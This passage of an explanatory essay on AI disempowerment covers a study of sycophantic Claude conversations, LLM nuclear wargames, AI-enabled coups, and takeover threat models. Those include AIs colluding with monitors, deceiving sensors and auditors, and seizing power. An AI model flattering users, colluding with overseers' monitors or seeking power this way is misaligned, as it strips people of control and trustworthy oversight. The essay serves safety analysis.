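Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software. The researchers also found that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted in ways they seemed to regret in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets sending a message may never tell Claude.

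Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise came at about the time Anthropic released new models, but it continued for months afterwards. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and the mix of people who do so may have changed during that time, so the study can't show that Claude became more disempowering.

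Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with the potential to disempower them. They were less positive when they had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but not when they had come to believe something false. This gives some support to the worry that people would choose flattering assistants over honest ones. Training an AI only on such ratings might make the problem worse, although a standard Anthropic model for scoring answers neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

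### From individual deference to society's loss of influence

A person who lets Claude write a message to her ex-partner gives up some control over her own life, but this barely reduces society's influence. Deference to AI would weaken that influence only if it affected important decisions, pushed many people in a similar direction and was hard to reverse.

Suppose 1% of voters do whatever an AI advises. If it confirms what each of them already thinks, the result of the election doesn't change. If they would otherwise have split evenly and the AI tells them all to vote for one candidate, her lead grows by one percentage point, and voters can still remove her at the next election. In the study, Claude distorted beliefs mostly by agreeing with users, which would tend to push people's views further apart rather than towards a single view. That could still do harm by making it harder for people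 to act together.

Another limitation is that the study sampled consumers. A finance minister's reliance on AI might matter more than that of a million people asking for dating advice. The study also did not follow users from one conversation to the next. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an adviser gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, so checking only how much harm a single answer can do misses the growing danger.

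Sharma and colleagues suggest that before AI replaces workers, people who use AI will compete with people who don't. If the AI users win and their work reflects the AI's values more than their own, the economy could drift away from what people want. The study doesn't measure whether this is happening.

Labour's share of income is a better indicator of whether the economy still needs people. A long fall in that share would fit the claim that AI is making workers less necessary, but higher profits or weaker unions could also cause such a fall.

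Labour's share is also a poor measure of influence. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 12%, total pay would still double, and workers might not feel they had lost anything. Conversely, if a company kept paying its managers to approve whatever its AI recommended, labour's share would stay the same even though the managers no longer decided anything.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore also want to track other measures, including how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how complicated laws have become. Sienicki and Sienicki rate human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but they warn that one number can't show who has the influence. The score might hardly change if power passed from ten million voters to ten executives, the outcome that critics of gradual disempowerment consider more likely.

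## Military and nuclear command as a test case

Nuclear command is the clearest case of power that could cause a catastrophe without being enough to dominate the world, because nine countries have nuclear weapons and control of any one arsenal would be enough to kill millions. It also meets several of the conditions that make delegation dangerous, since a leader may have only minutes to decide and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

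AI may do so much of the work before a nuclear launch decision that little remains for a person to decide. This is a more realistic worry than a government letting an AI make the decision itself, which no nuclear-armed government has announced it will do.

### From sensor to launch

A country retaliates against a suspected nuclear attack in five stages. Satellites and radars detect something, and a warning centre judges whether it is an attack. Advisers then give the leader options, the leader authorises one, and crews carry out the order. In the United States, the president can authorise a launch without anyone else's agreement.

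AI could enter at any of these stages. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and AI could change how they process, verify and present the information. The US military's strategy for linking its command systems has three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that AI is central to "make sense" and that integrating nuclear command is one of the strategy's five priorities.

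AI could also draft the options that commanders choose from. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a list of responses that omits more creative solutions. The American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to adopt such tools, so each has competitive reasons not to hold back.

Requiring a person's authorisation does not guarantee that the person makes the decision. Suppose a warning system tells a president with 99% confidence that 200 missiles are on their way, and she has six minutes to respond. She can't examine the satellite data herself. If her country's policy is to launch before the missiles land, she has the formal authority, but the warning system has most of the real authority. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and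 colleagues, 2024) warns that an AI adviser could gain the same kind of power if leaders come to rely on it. The president could still refuse to launch, and she might well do so if she knew how often warning systems had been wrong.

### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tensions were high because three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, even though his computer rated the warning as highly reliable.

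Petrov couldn't be sure of this. He later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new satellite system, and that ground radars had detected nothing. He was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything, but he determined what his superiors heard. Even if he had reported an attack, they might have waited for radar confirmation, so the common claim that he prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence. A government that promised to have a human authorise every launch could keep its promise and still give Petrov's job to software.

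### What a machine would have done

Software in Petrov's place would have been right or wrong depending on its rules. If it had reported an attack whenever the satellite data indicated one with high confidence, it would have raised the alarm. If it had required radar to confirm the satellite warning, it would have waited, and the radars would have shown nothing. A rule to ignore fewer than 100 missiles would also have worked that night. But it would have failed in November 1979, when data from a training exercise got into the live American system and screens showed a massive Soviet attack.

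A more sophisticated system would weigh the probabilities. Suppose that one real attack in 100 would look like five missiles. The system then has to compare the chance of such an attack that night with the chance that a fault would produce the same picture. The table uses invented numbers to show the resulting probability that the attack is real.

| Chance of an attack that night | System expects such a fault one night in 1,000 | System expects such a fault one night in a million |
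|---|---|---|
| Quiet period: 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 9% |
| Crisis: 1 in 100 | 9% | 99% |

The satellite data are identical in all four cases. The answer changes with the level of international tension and the system's estimate of how reliable its sensors are. Reliability is the harder of the two to estimate, because Oko had entered service only the year before and its designers had not foreseen this combination of sun and cloud. Petrov's distrust amounted to a high estimate of the fault rate. An AI could make an equally high estimate, but only if its developers designed it to or its training data included enough unusual faults.

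Decision time matters as much as the rule for when to launch. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and ground radars might detect it 15 minutes before it lands, so a leader who waits for the radars still has some time to decide. But a missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in ten minutes or less. Waiting for a second sensor to confirm it might leave the leader no time to launch before impact, so following the same cautious rule could mean accepting the first strike.

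A country can wait before retaliating if enough of its weapons would survive an attack, for example on submarines at sea. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system that relied on waiting. By most accounts, it would pass on a launch order only if its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, and even then a small crew had to act, so a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds would not have triggered it. The Arms Control Association wants the major nuclear powers to move away from prompt retaliation, which would make warning errors less dangerous whether people or machines made them.

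### Whether AI could make warning safer

An AI trained on years of satellite images might have recognised the reflection immediately. It could also compare data from many sensors within seconds, giving people more time to think. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists further benefits in planning, maintenance and nuclear surety (keeping weapons safe from accidents and unauthorised use). It also argues that AI could strengthen human oversight, but that people must keep the critical decisions. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier view that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks.

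Petrov's story is also weaker evidence for human judgement than it seems. He thought that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack. And the known cases may be a biased sample, because if an officer had ever turned a false alarm into a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it.

The main difficulty is that developers would have to train and test a warning AI on simulated attacks, because no country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack. They could measure how well it recognises clouds, but not how often it would miss a real attack or mistake something unprecedented for one. An intruder might also corrupt its data. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) says that AI improves strategic warning but also brings new vulnerabilities that could lead to accidental escalation. Militaries want faster systems so that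 they can act before their rivals. If both sides speed up, the time AI saves may not give either side's leaders any longer to think.

Much of the danger depends on which way the AI can push a decision. If it can cast doubt on an alarm but never raise one, its errors could delay the response to a real attack but couldn't cause a launch against an imaginary one. This arrangement would suit a country whose weapons can survive a first strike, but it would be much less attractive to one that fears losing its whole arsenal in the first ten minutes.

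States may have reasons to automate nuclear command other than accuracy. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a leader would carry out a threat that would destroy both countries, and automatic retaliation reduces that doubt. But a system that leaders can't call off could also launch an attack in response to a false alarm.

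### Language models in the leader's place

AI might influence how a country responds to a warning even if people keep control of the warning itself. Several experiments have tested this by having language models play national leaders.

In the best-known early experiment, from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. They played each of three scenarios ten times per model. No model significantly reduced tensions over any scenario, even when the game began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in at most about 0.2% of their actions, but GPT-3.5 still averaged 1.2 nuclear strikes per game in the neutral scenario. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained for safety or to follow instructions chose nuclear strikes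 about 7% of the time.

This tendency may not be unique to language models. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research in which wargames that relied heavily on computers were more likely to end in nuclear use.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison with people, used a wargame with no nuclear options. In it, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and three OpenAI models simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 matched them on only ten and GPT-4o on nine. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let an AI weapon select targets, but all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive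 sociopaths made no significant difference, so the models were poor substitutes for real people.

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in longer simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

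In 95% of the games, the conflict reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear weapons on the battlefield. In 76%, it reached the threat of a strategic attack on the enemy's homeland. Payne's count for each level includes games that went above it, and strategic threats rank above tactical use, so the 95% may include games in which a model only made threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme and the game's random accidents turned it into all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available.

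Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios they were part of. Still, the result suggests that a model that looks restrained in tests without deadlines could give much more aggressive advice in a real crisis.

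Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found much less nuclear use in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). They gave eight models many versions of 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, but every model chose actual use in less than 2%.

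Part of the gap between under 2% and 95% arises because the first figure is a share of choices and the second is a share of games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, so the two models made over 30 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, almost half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rivalry in Payne's games, where each model was trying to win and had to respond to the other's attacks.

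The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and in the escalation scenarios a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

The language a model reasons in can affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent without risk. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English rate to 93%. GPT-5.2 and several others recommended a launch almost every time in every language. Several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes, so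 Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game, which removed a safeguard that might have worked in practice.

These experiments show that a model's advice can change when there is a deadline, when the prompt is translated, or when the same test is run again. They also show that good behaviour in one test doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another. This is a serious problem when the user has six minutes and can't check the model's reasoning. The experiments can't be used to estimate the chance of a nuclear war, because the countries are often fictional, no leader faces real consequences, and nobody has compared the models with experts playing the same nuclear games. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested.

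### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear powers have promised, in varying words, that only people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed to keeping humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons in a joint paper in 2022, according to SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025). An American official later called on China and Russia to make similar statements, according to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

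The promises differ in wording in a way that would have mattered in 1983. The 2022 paper promises human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use, which would seem to cover Petrov's job, while a promise about the decision alone would not. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* describes the overall agreement as a "broad but loose consensus".

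In September 2026, the Arms Control Association wrote that the principle still had no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding anyone to account, and that the nuclear-armed states had not held sustained talks about putting it into practice. The same month, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned that countries were already adding AI to their nuclear systems without adequate safety frameworks. It called on every nuclear-armed country to review its safeguards with AI in mind. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, had expired in February.

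Even a precise promise would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz note that a 1987 treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not another that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Nothing comparable exists for software. A government could show inspectors an officer at a console, but it would struggle to prove that the officer's judgement still affected the decision.

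The Arms Control Association proposes a binding agreement on human control, and technical talks about automatic "firebreaks" that would block any AI action leading to nuclear escalation. An agreement would help most with measures that would put a country at a disadvantage if it adopted them alone. A country has good reason to take some other precautions whatever its rivals do. For example, keeping independent people in its own warning centre makes it less likely to start a war by mistake and suffer the retaliation.

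### Armed forces that don't need soldiers

The final stage of the chain also depends on people, who have to carry out the order. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that replacing those people with AI could help a very small group, or even one person, seize power in a country. The AI could help them simply by obeying their orders, without malfunctioning or pursuing a goal of its own.

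Coups have often failed because soldiers wouldn't cooperate, an obstacle plotters would not face with armed drones that obeyed only them. In April 1961 four retired French generals took control of Algiers, but President Charles de Gaulle ordered the troops by radio not to obey them. Many conscripts heard the speech and refused to help, and the revolt collapsed within days. In August 1991 Soviet special forces did not carry out a planned assault on the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed soon afterwards.

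Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways AI could enable a coup. A head of government might openly insist that military AI systems obey him personally. Someone at an AI company might secretly train its systems to be loyal to that person, and those systems might pass the loyalty on when they help build their successors. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup. The proposed safeguards include AI systems that follow the law and refuse to assist a coup, independent tests for hidden loyalties, and rules that prevent any one person from controlling a large part of the armed forces.

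Armies are still far from being able to operate without soldiers, and a new ruler would also need officials and the public to comply. But plotters may need only enough force to hold the capital while other units hesitate.

AI could also make coups harder. Soldiers have stopped coups but have also joined many, and an AI that reliably refused unlawful orders might protect a constitution better than they do. But such an AI would have to judge which orders are lawful. If it judges wrongly, it may disobey a legitimate government, and if its commander can overrule or retrain it, the protection disappears.

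The same trade-off applies to nuclear orders. In 1974, as President Richard Nixon's position collapsed, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told military commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. He had no clear legal right to do this, and in a real attack the delay could have been harmful. An automated chain of command would have carried out the president's order at once, however unstable he was.

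## How takeover by one AI differs from loss of control to many

If each of the nine nuclear-armed countries automated its command system with its own AI, no AI would control more than one arsenal, and none could take over the world. People could still lose control of all nine arsenals, either because the AIs acted together or because each malfunctioned or rebelled independently. The table compares takeover by one dominant AI with these two ways of losing control to many.

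| | One AI takes over | Many AIs seize power | Many AIs gain influence without a revolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be true | One AI is misaligned and far ahead of every rival | Several AIs are misaligned and act together, or separately at about the same time | Institutions stop needing people, and votes, laws and ownership don't make up for it |
| Warning | Possibly none, if the AI hides its aims until it can win | Probably some, from failures of weaker systems | Years of it, but alongside rising prosperity |
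| Point of no return | When nobody can stop the AI, which may be before it acts | When people and the remaining AIs can't contain the ones that have turned | No clear moment |
| Who could stop it | Mainly its developer, before it gets far ahead | Developers, operators, governments and any AIs that stay loyal | Voters, owners and governments, if enough of them act together |
| Part delegation plays | Useful to the AI but not essential | Gives the AIs much of the access they use | Main cause |

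A takeover by one AI depends mostly on technology, because one system has to get far ahead before anyone can respond. If AI improves more slowly, people have years to notice that weaker systems are misbehaving. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe then has to explain why companies and governments would keep giving such systems power, and the usual explanation is competition. But the AIs in these slower scenarios need less ability, because they start with access that people gave them.

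More warning doesn't necessarily make people safer. Kasirzadeh draws the build-up of AI harms as a zigzag, in which society partly recovers after each disruption but becomes more fragile overall. In her scenario for 2040, criminals first break into household devices to steal identities. Later, networks of hijacked devices attack power grids, and each attack is a little more sophisticated than the last. A government that repaired the damage every time might reasonably conclude that its defences were working, even though recovery may have become impossible years before the final shock. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to measure the critical threshold, so a government couldn't use her account to tell how close it was.

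### Carlsmith's types of vulnerability

Carlsmith classifies these situations by what AIs could do if people made no effort to restrict them. People are in a "vulnerability condition" if an AI or group of AIs would then have a realistic chance of getting away with some kind of rogue behaviour. If AIs have that chance despite the restrictions, safety depends on them not wanting to take it.

A vulnerability is global if a failure could end with humanity losing control altogether, and local otherwise. An AI that could stop its developer from changing its goals, but could not escape or take over anything else, would create a local vulnerability. Carlsmith classifies vulnerabilities by loss of control rather than number of deaths, so an AI that could kill twenty million people by causing a blackout would also create a local vulnerability if people remained in charge afterwards. Much of the danger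 from partial delegation is local.

Power-seeking is easy if it is very likely to succeed. Someone might get away with robbing the local drug store, but the real chance of failure gives them a reason not to try.

Carlsmith calls power-seeking unilateral if one AI is enough to cause the loss of control, and multilateral if it takes several. He counts every running copy of a model as a separate AI. Copies are more likely than different models to share goals, but they may not, because each copy might want power only for itself, as clones of a ruthless egoist would.

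Multilateral power-seeking can be coordinated or uncoordinated. It is coordinated if an AI meant to monitor another knowingly approves the other's dangerous behaviour. The two needn't exchange messages if each can predict what the other will do. It is uncoordinated if one company's AI goes rogue, people ask a second company's AI for help, and that AI then goes rogue for reasons of its own.

The classic takeover story describes a vulnerability that is global, easy and unilateral. The nine nuclear AIs would create a multilateral vulnerability, and whether it was global would depend on whether people could recover control after a war.

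### Why losing control to many AIs requires more but may be harder to rule out

More has to go wrong for many AIs to take control than for one to do so, because all the AIs involved have to be misaligned. This is less likely if their developers train them in different ways.

Coordinated power-seeking also requires that the AIs be able to make a deal and prefer it to the alternatives. If they want different things, sharing power makes success worth less to each. Suppose an AI values sole control of the world at 100 and continued cooperation with people at 40. If it had to share control equally with three other AIs, and valued its quarter share at 25, it would do better to keep cooperating with people even if a revolt were certain to succeed. Carlsmith adds that someone who predicts such a deal must explain why the AIs would make it with one another and not with people, who could also offer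 them a share.

People lose control to several uncoordinated AIs only if the AIs go rogue at about the same time. Suppose three AIs will each go rogue at a random moment in the next ten years, and people lose control only if all three are at large at once. If people need six months to contain each one, the chance of losing control is about 0.7%. If they need two years, it is about 10%. The ability to contain one AI quickly therefore protects people against several, unless a shared trigger such as a war makes them all go rogue together.

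Carlsmith thinks vulnerability to many AIs will be harder to avoid than vulnerability to a single dominant one, because people would probably use other AIs to keep any one AI from dominating. A company that wanted to contain a superintelligent AI would need extremely good security, and it might have to rely on nearly as capable AIs for much of that security. If those AIs colluded with the one they were guarding, or rebelled separately, the company would have few other defenses.

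Carlsmith mentions that other help might come from AIs that aren't agents or that care only about short tasks, such as looking for flaws in code. People could also use tools whose behaviour they can verify, and in some areas defence may be easy enough for weaker systems to hold off stronger ones. Carlsmith still expects the default path to lead to some kind of global vulnerability.

This claim is about what people will have to rely on, and it doesn't imply that disaster is more likely than not. Even if people find it nearly impossible to avoid depending on many AIs, they could still be less likely to lose control to them than to a single dominant AI, because more AIs would have to turn against people.

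### Seven scenarios by speed, number and goals

Seven well-known scenarios show that the speed of AI progress does not determine whether one AI or many gain control. The scenarios also differ in how the AIs come to have the wrong goals. In outer misalignment, an AI learns the goal its developers trained it towards, but they chose that goal badly. In inner misalignment, it learns a different goal.

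| Scenario | Progress | AIs in control at the end | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic takeover | Sudden | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Sudden | Many | Outer |
| Going out with a whimper | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| Deceived sensors | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| Production web | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| Cascade of automation failures | Gradual | Many | Inner |
| One project pulls ahead | Gradual | One, after a period with many | Outer or inner |

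The flash economy scenario resembles Critch's production web but unfolds faster. After a breakthrough, several AIs become superintelligent within months, and each runs a large part of an industry. They avoid fighting by dividing the Earth and the space above it among themselves. People enjoy a year of free housing and luxury goods before they discover they can no longer stop the factories.

In Christiano's story about deceived sensors, developers train AIs to make the world look good to human judges. A factory's AI colludes with its auditors to report profits that don't exist. People respond with better monitoring, which works for a while. Eventually, the AIs find it easier to control what the sensors show than to do what people want, and they disempower anyone who might interfere.

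The quality of the AIs' goals affects how much warning people get and when the point of no return comes. In the whimper scenario, the AIs pursue fairly good measures of what people want, so there are few accidents and people get little warning. AIs that want only to maximise production have less reason to hide the damage they do, so people would probably see more accidents. But these AIs could also become dangerous sooner, because they would only have to be strong enough to resist people, without needing to deceive them.

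All seven scenarios involve capable, general AI agents, so they leave out some of the ways delegation could end in catastrophe, such as the breakdown of a narrow AI that runs a power grid.

### How one actor could pull ahead after a period of shared power

A world with many powerful AIs might not stay that way. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) thought that a country 30 years ahead of all others during or after the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world. He roughly estimated that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the world of 1910. If AI progress is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, as he assumed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage.

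A company could gain such a lead without out-inventing the rest of the world, by using everything its rivals published and keeping its own discoveries secret while it lived on investors' money. Secrets do leak, but the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would be able to gain a decisive advantage.

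In his scenario, the leading company starts a year ahead, and leaks cut its lead to six months. He compares this to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but his own conversion gives only 5 to 50 years. Six months would therefore be enough only if progress were at least 60 times faster than it was then.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 300 secret discoveries and its rivals make 100 a year, so they need three years to catch up. If everyone then works ten times faster, the rivals catch up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would need 3,000 secret discoveries. If most progress is public, this is almost as hard as it would have been to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in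 the twentieth century.

Kokotajlo concludes, "My original argument was wrong," though he defends parts of it. He thinks a company that did 30% of the strategically important research at the start would probably still get a decisive advantage. A commenter suggested that leaks and spying might not speed up as much as research does, which would make secrets easier to keep. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the shrinking lead.

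He also points out that a company could gain control of a government through lobbying and activism, aided by its technology, without having to defeat it in a war. He usually imagines that AIs have already taken over the company by then. Partial delegation could make this easier, for example if a tax office, an army and a central bank each gave limited authority to the same company's AI.

### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

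Whether one AI can eliminate its rivals also depends on how quickly they can protect themselves. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race between two AIs that both seek power. The first to emerge tries to disable the second before it becomes a threat. Three lengths of time determine the result:

- lag time (LT), how much later the second AI begins its development
- attack time (AT), how long the first AI needs to plan and carry out an attack
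- defence time (DT), how long the second AI needs to prepare a defence

Both AIs also need the same amount of time, TT, to become able to attack or defend at all. Counting from the start of the first AI's development, the attack comes at TT + AT and the defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. Since TT appears in both sums, it makes no difference, and the first AI prevails if

AT < LT + DT.

Suppose the second AI lags the first by 60 days, an attack takes 6 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. The first AI attacks on day 6, counting from when it becomes able to, but the second can't have its defence ready until day 63, so the first prevails. If the lag is instead 15 days and an attack takes 30, with a defence still taking 3, the second AI is ready on day 18, twelve days before the attack, and both survive. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat these numbers as averages with modest uncertainty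 around them, the chance of a single winner is almost 100% in the first example and about 0.3% in the second.

The late starter can lose even if defending is much quicker than attacking. Its advantage is that it only has to survive. Wu (2022) argues in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, that building enough power to resist a rival usually takes less time than building enough to dominate one. The United States, for example, did not gain control of the world when it alone had atomic bombs.

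Extra rivals make a single winner less likely. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the leading AI has at least a 92% chance of beating one rival. If it faced ten rivals with an independent 92% chance against each, its chance of beating them all would be 43%. It would also have to divide its resources among the attacks. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has another reason to defend itself rather than attack, because a rival that is secretly ahead might strike first.

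The model simplifies by assuming that the AIs can't bargain, that they meet only once, and that a successful defence protects against every later attack. Nobody knows the real values of the three times. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively suggest that attacks may be quicker than defences when both sides invest little, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. With enough investment, the defender may find nearly all the flaws.

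### Adding delegation to the model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that AIs without internet access would need longer both to attack and to defend. Their model does not include delegation, but it can be extended to cases where people have already given an AI the access it needs.

In the example where both AIs survive, suppose the first AI spends 20 of the 30 days of attack time getting into the rival's systems and 10 on the attack itself. If a company has already hired the first AI to manage the data centre where the rival runs, the attack time falls to 10 days. LT + DT is still 18 days, so the first AI now prevails, although it is no more intelligent than before.

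Delegation can also help the defender. If the data centre had planned to put the second AI in charge of its security, that AI might need one day to prepare a defence instead of three. In this example it would still lose, because the attack would come on day 10 and it couldn't begin to respond until day 15. The owner could protect the data centre by keeping the first AI out, or by noticing the attack and withdrawing that AI's access within the 10 days.

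The extension is less useful for a conflict between an AI and people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that even their original model fits such a conflict, because lag time has no natural meaning for people and a war to disempower humanity would be more like a conventional war than a cyberattack. With control of a power grid, an AI might need seconds rather than months to black out a country, but it would be hardly any closer to governing it.

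### One or many principals, one or many AIs

So far, the comparison has counted only the AIs, but the number of people giving them orders matters too. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify delegation by both numbers. An institution counts as a single principal if its members agree well enough for an AI to treat it as one person. Power grids can provide an example of each case:

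| | One AI | Many AIs |
|---|---|---|
| One principal | An operator's AI balances the grid as the operator wants | The operator's balancing AI relies on reserve power that its trading AI has just sold |
| Many principals | In a shortage, a hospital authority and an army give the same AI conflicting orders | Two countries' AIs each plan to import the same 500 megawatts in an emergency |

Critch and Krueger say that most technical safety research up to 2020 was about one principal and one AI. They describe three abilities a principal needs: to understand what the AI will do, to tell it what to do, and to regain control if both fail. A principal could have all three and still face the problems in the other cells. Each country in the last cell could understand, instruct and switch off its own AI, but both countries would still run short of power if they had the same emergency on the same evening.

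Solving the case of one principal and one AI could hasten the harder cases, which involve several principals or several AIs. If a company built a powerful AI that reliably did what its owner wanted, customers would want to buy copies and competitors would try to build their own. Governments would want a say in how the company used it, and the company's founders might disagree about how to use it once they saw what it could do. Critch and Krueger call this expectation the multiplicity thesis.

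Critch and Krueger set out an optimistic and a pessimistic view of whether people would cope with many principals and many AIs. Optimists can cite the Montreal Protocol, in which countries agreed to ban the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Pessimists can cite the flash crash of 2010, or the First World War, when generals had machine guns and poison gas but no tactics suited to them. Critch and Krueger don't choose between these views, but they recommend preparing before society needs the solutions. That seems sensible, because AIs that can be copied in an afternoon could spread widely if an agreement took another 14 years.

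Catastrophe could also come from an AI that no single developer built. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, a group releases a powerful AI to manage an online platform for machine learning. People can still control it because it lacks one key ability. Around the same time, another group publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, which the AI finds and uses. Both groups could have tested their own work thoroughly and found nothing wrong. To prevent this, somebody would have to assess what publicly available systems could do together, and neither group would have much reason to pay for that.

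## Whether rival AIs would keep one another in check

If people can't restrain a powerful AI, they might rely on other AIs to do it, much as rival states restrain one another. This would work only if some of the AIs were on people's side and didn't collude with the rest. Any war between the AIs would also have to do less damage than a takeover.

### The safety case for many AIs

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, whose Lag-Attack-Defence model predicts when one AI will eliminate its rivals, think people are probably safer if none does. They imagine that each new power-seeking AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, the winner has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned, so people will almost certainly have allies, which might be enough to protect humanity. People could also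 have some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

Their judgement is tentative. They accept that if AIs were likely to keep fighting one another, people might be safer taking a single gamble on one winner.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, gives reasons to think that a balance among many AIs could last. Weaker AIs could combine against a leader before it extends its lead. In strategy games such as Civilization, a small lead grows when one person plays against the computer, because more resources bring faster growth. But when several people play, they see the danger and combine against the leader. Similarly, if the strongest of five AIs had 30 units of power and the others had 20 each, it could defeat any one of them but not two together.

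The leading AI could escape being kept in check by its rivals only by growing extremely fast, and Millidge doubts that it would. Training a new model currently takes three to six months, so an AI that was a few months ahead could improve itself only once or twice before its rivals did the same.

People would also get more than one try at alignment, whereas they could not learn from their mistake if the first powerful AI took over the world. Millidge thinks researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without seeing it or its predecessors. Developers later aligned it reasonably well by trial and error on weaker systems.

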